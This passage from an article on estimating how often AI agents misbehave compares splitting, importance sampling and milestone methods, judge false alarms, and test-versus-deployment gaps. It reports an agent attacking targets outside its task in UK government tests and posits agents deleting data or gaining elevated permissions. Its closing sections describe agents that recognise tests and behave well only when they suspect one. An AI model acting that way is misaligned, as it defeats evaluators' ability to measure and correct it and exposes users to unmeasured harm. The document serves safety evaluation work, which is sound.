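None of these tools can copy somebody else's server. A bank, an email provider or a public website keeps its own records, and an agent can change them only through the actions the service allows. Planarian works around this by recording how to reverse each supported change, such as by restoring the old values in a database. In tests of system and database administration, this added only 1% to 3% to the time a task took. But the walkers still share one copy of the records, so two that need the same account in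 different states can't use it at the same time.

Many actions can't be reversed. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves its state, gets approval for the purchase and authorises payment to a supplier. If it then returns to the saved state to consider another supplier, its own files have no record of the payment, but the payment is still authorised. The agent could ask for approval again or buy a second laptop.

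Splitting would also be more dangerous on live services than plain sampling, because it multiplies the runs that are closest to causing harm. If one run in 10,000 comes close to emptying a customer's account, the program might make a hundred copies of it. An evaluator therefore needs a simulated bank, both to make copying possible and to keep the copies from doing damage. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies splitting to computer networks that are entirely simulated. Whenever a run reaches a new level, the program stores everything it needs to restart the run from that point.

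### What long tasks change

Agents have natural pauses between actions, when the evaluator can record a complete state. Their actions can also supply a progress score. In Yang and colleagues' example, an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes data. Gaining the permissions is an obvious intermediate level, and an outside evaluator can detect it from the record of commands without seeing the model's activations.

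Copying a run that has reached a dangerous situation also saves more computation when the task is long. Suppose one run in 100 gets hold of an administrator's password by turn 40 of a 50-turn task. Finding one such run takes 100 runs of 40 turns, or 4,000 turns on average, and generating ten different endings from it takes only 100 more. Finding ten separate runs with the password would take about 40,000 turns. The ten copies give less information than ten separate runs if their shared history strongly affects the outcome, but they take about a tenth of the computation.

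Redrawing after every turn is dangerous because each redraw eliminates more of the original families. Most turns aren't worth a redraw. In a typical run that Dong and colleagues examined, 77% of the steps only read information, for example by searching a file. An evaluator could redraw only after actions that change something or give the agent new access, though a read-only step can also matter if it reveals a password.

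A learned score may help where no obvious intermediate level exists. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a program copies the environment at each decision point, tries every permitted type of action for one turn, and lets the same model finish the task from there. It records whether each branch succeeded and whether it contained a critical error, then trains a predictor on the results. The predicted risk of a critical error is close to a prefix value. The program tries every type of action however unlikely the agent was to choose it, and attaches no weights, so the experiment isn't splitting. But an evaluator could use such a predictor to group walkers.

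Importance sampling has a large practical advantage for agents because it needs no copies. Each run starts from the beginning with the altered model. The probabilities of tool results and user messages cancel out of the importance weight, since they are the same for both models given the same history. The evaluator therefore needs only the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote.

However, an agent writes many tokens. In a task with 50 turns of 400 tokens each, a difference of 0.1% per token in the same direction changes the weight by a factor of about 480 million. Yang and colleagues' tests were far too short to show whether their method controls this. An evaluator could reduce the problem by altering the model for only a few turns. If the decisive moment always comes when the agent finds a password, the evaluator could use the altered model for that turn and the original for the rest.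 This would miss any failure that begins at another turn.

Pernice and Aranguri's logit path extrapolation also avoids copying. They suggest applying it to whole multi-turn evaluations, with the evaluator extrapolating from blends of the agent's model and a less safe version. They tested it only on single harmful requests to Qwen 3 4B, a small model. The 30-fold saving they report is for distinguishing requests the model sometimes obeys from those it never obeyed in 100,000 attempts, an easier task than estimating a probability accurately.

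### Earlier attempts with cars and milestones

Researchers used adaptive splitting on self-driving software well before anyone tried it on chatbots. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, estimated how often a commercial driving system would crash in simulated traffic. They varied the traffic scenario and reran the whole simulation each time, as subset simulation does with prompts, so they didn't need to copy a drive halfway through. An evaluator could test agents the same way by varying the task or the contents of the test environment, but each variation would require a complete run. Many agent failures also lack a natural progress score, whereas progress towards a crash can be measured by, for example, how close two cars come to each other.

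Later work on driving included methods that sample from an altered distribution. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses deep importance sampling, in which a neural network helps find scenarios likely to cause a failure.

The closest precedent for language-model agents is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), which estimated an agent's chance of completing a difficult task that it almost never finished. Phuong and colleagues divided the task into milestones, measured the agent's chance of completing each part, and multiplied those probabilities. Splitting with fixed levels uses the same formula.

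With milestones, the evaluator starts each later part of the task from a prepared state in which the earlier parts are already complete, whereas splitting starts from the states the agent reached by itself, in the proportions in which it reached them. Suppose an agent completes the first half of a task 5% of the time. Half of those successes leave it with well-organised notes and a 40% chance of finishing, and the other half leave it with a 2% chance. The average chance of finishing from there is 21%, so the agent's overall chance is 0.05 × 0.21, or about 1%. If the prepared state has no notes and gives the agent a 2% chance, the milestone estimate is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%, about a tenth of the true value. If the prepared state is better than the agent would usually reach, the estimate will be too high.

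Højmark and colleagues (2024) tested the approach in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They found that milestones reduce the variance compared with plain sampling but bias the estimates, which were too low for many realistic tasks. They also tested another of Phuong and colleagues' methods, in which an expert picks the best of several actions that the agent suggests. It underestimated success even more because it corrected wrongly for the expert's help. For example, suppose that three of ten suggestions would have worked, but the method gives the expert's choice a probability of one in ten. The estimate is then three times too low after one choice and 243 times too low after five such choices.

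Højmark and colleagues recommended that evaluators draw on the literature on Monte Carlo estimation. The 2026 methods do so for text, but apparently no one has taken the obvious next step of repeating the milestone experiments with copied agent states.

### When counting is enough

Some dangerous behaviours of current agents are common enough to count. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026), the agent attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another of the Institute's tests that year, dangerous behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%).

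The table shows how many runs an evaluator would need for a relative error of 10%. The last column is for the idealised splitting algorithm with a perfect progress score, counting each replacement as a full run.

| Rate | Plain sampling | Idealised splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 29.2% | 240 | 280 |
| 8.2% | 1,120 | 880 |
| 6.3% | 1,490 | 1,050 |

At a rate of 29.2%, splitting would need more runs than simply counting hits. At the two lower rates, it would save at most between a fifth and a third of the runs, and that ignores the extra work of saving states and scoring runs. Ten hits in 122 runs leave a wide 95% interval, from 4% to about 15%, but the simple way to narrow it is to do more runs. For a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000, the same calculation gives 10 million plain runs or about 14,500 with splitting, so copying agents could be worth the trouble.

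### When the judge errs more often than the agent

No sampler can correct a judge's false alarms. False alarms are likely to be more common with agents, because their long records contain many steps that could look suspicious. If an agent deletes data without permission in one run in 100,000, and the judge catches every such case but also flags some harmless runs, the estimated rate will include those harmless runs.

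| Harmless runs flagged | Estimated rate | Error | Flagged runs to read to find 100 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00101 | 101 times too high | 10,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00011 | 11 times too high | 1,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00002 | twice too high | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000011 | 10% too high | 110 |

In the first row, if a new version of the agent misbehaved twice as often, the estimate would rise by only 1%, and the evaluator would probably miss the change.

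To correct an estimate by subtracting the judge's false-alarm rate, the evaluator has to know that rate extremely precisely. If people check 100,000 harmless runs and find that the judge wrongly flags 100 of them, the false-alarm rate is 0.001, give or take 0.0001. That uncertainty is ten times the probability being estimated. Reducing it to a tenth of that probability would take a billion checked runs, a hundred times as many as plain sampling with a perfect judge needs for the same precision.

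Reading the flagged runs is much more practical. With splitting, the evaluator should sample them in proportion to their weights, then multiply the estimate by the share that are real. The evaluator may need to read more runs than the table shows, because several hits may be copies of the same false alarm. Splitting can produce many such copies if the judge's score guides the copying, because the program then makes more copies of runs that the judge wrongly scores as misbehaviour.

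A program can check some results of an agent's actions directly, which is often impossible with text replies. For example, it can check whether a database still exists at the end of a run, with almost no false alarms. A judge then only needs to review the few runs where the database is gone and decide whether the agent had permission to delete it.

### When the test differs from deployment

Even with a perfect sampler and a perfect judge, a test can underestimate how often an agent misbehaves in real use, because the situations that trigger a failure may be more common there. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in 2% of tasks where the disk is full, and never otherwise. If one test run in 1,000 has a full disk, the measured probability is 0.00002. If one real task in 20 does, the probability in use is 0.001, fifty times as high. An evaluator who knows to look for full disks can measure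 the 2% separately and multiply it by the share of real tasks with a full disk. Splitting could help measure the 2%, but that share has to come from records of actual use.

If an agent recognises tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour can differ from the rate in real use. Suppose an agent realises in nine runs out of ten that it is being tested and then behaves perfectly. In the remaining runs, it misbehaves with probability 0.0001. The overall rate under test is then 0.00001, and an unbiased method will average that figure however often the evaluator repeats it. If the agent never suspects a test in real use, the true rate there is ten times higher. Tests can also overestimate the rate, because an agent may attack targets more readily if it believes they are simulated.

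Splitting could help a little if the agent sometimes writes down its suspicions. The evaluator could group walkers by whether they have mentioned a test, give more places to those that haven't, and calculate the rate of misbehaviour among them. In the example, this would recover 0.0001 only if the walkers that haven't mentioned a test also haven't noticed one, and an agent could suspect a test without writing it down.

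Copying trajectories can make it easier for an agent to recognise that it is being tested. The evaluator has to replace live services with simulated ones, which may have too few customers or no history before last week. When a saved computer is restored, its clock can jump and its connections to the outside world may fail. Plain sampling and importance sampling don't need saved states, so they can use a more realistic environment, provided the agent can't do harm there. Before using splitting, an evaluator could run a few hundred ordinary trials in both environments and compare how often the agent mentions being tested.
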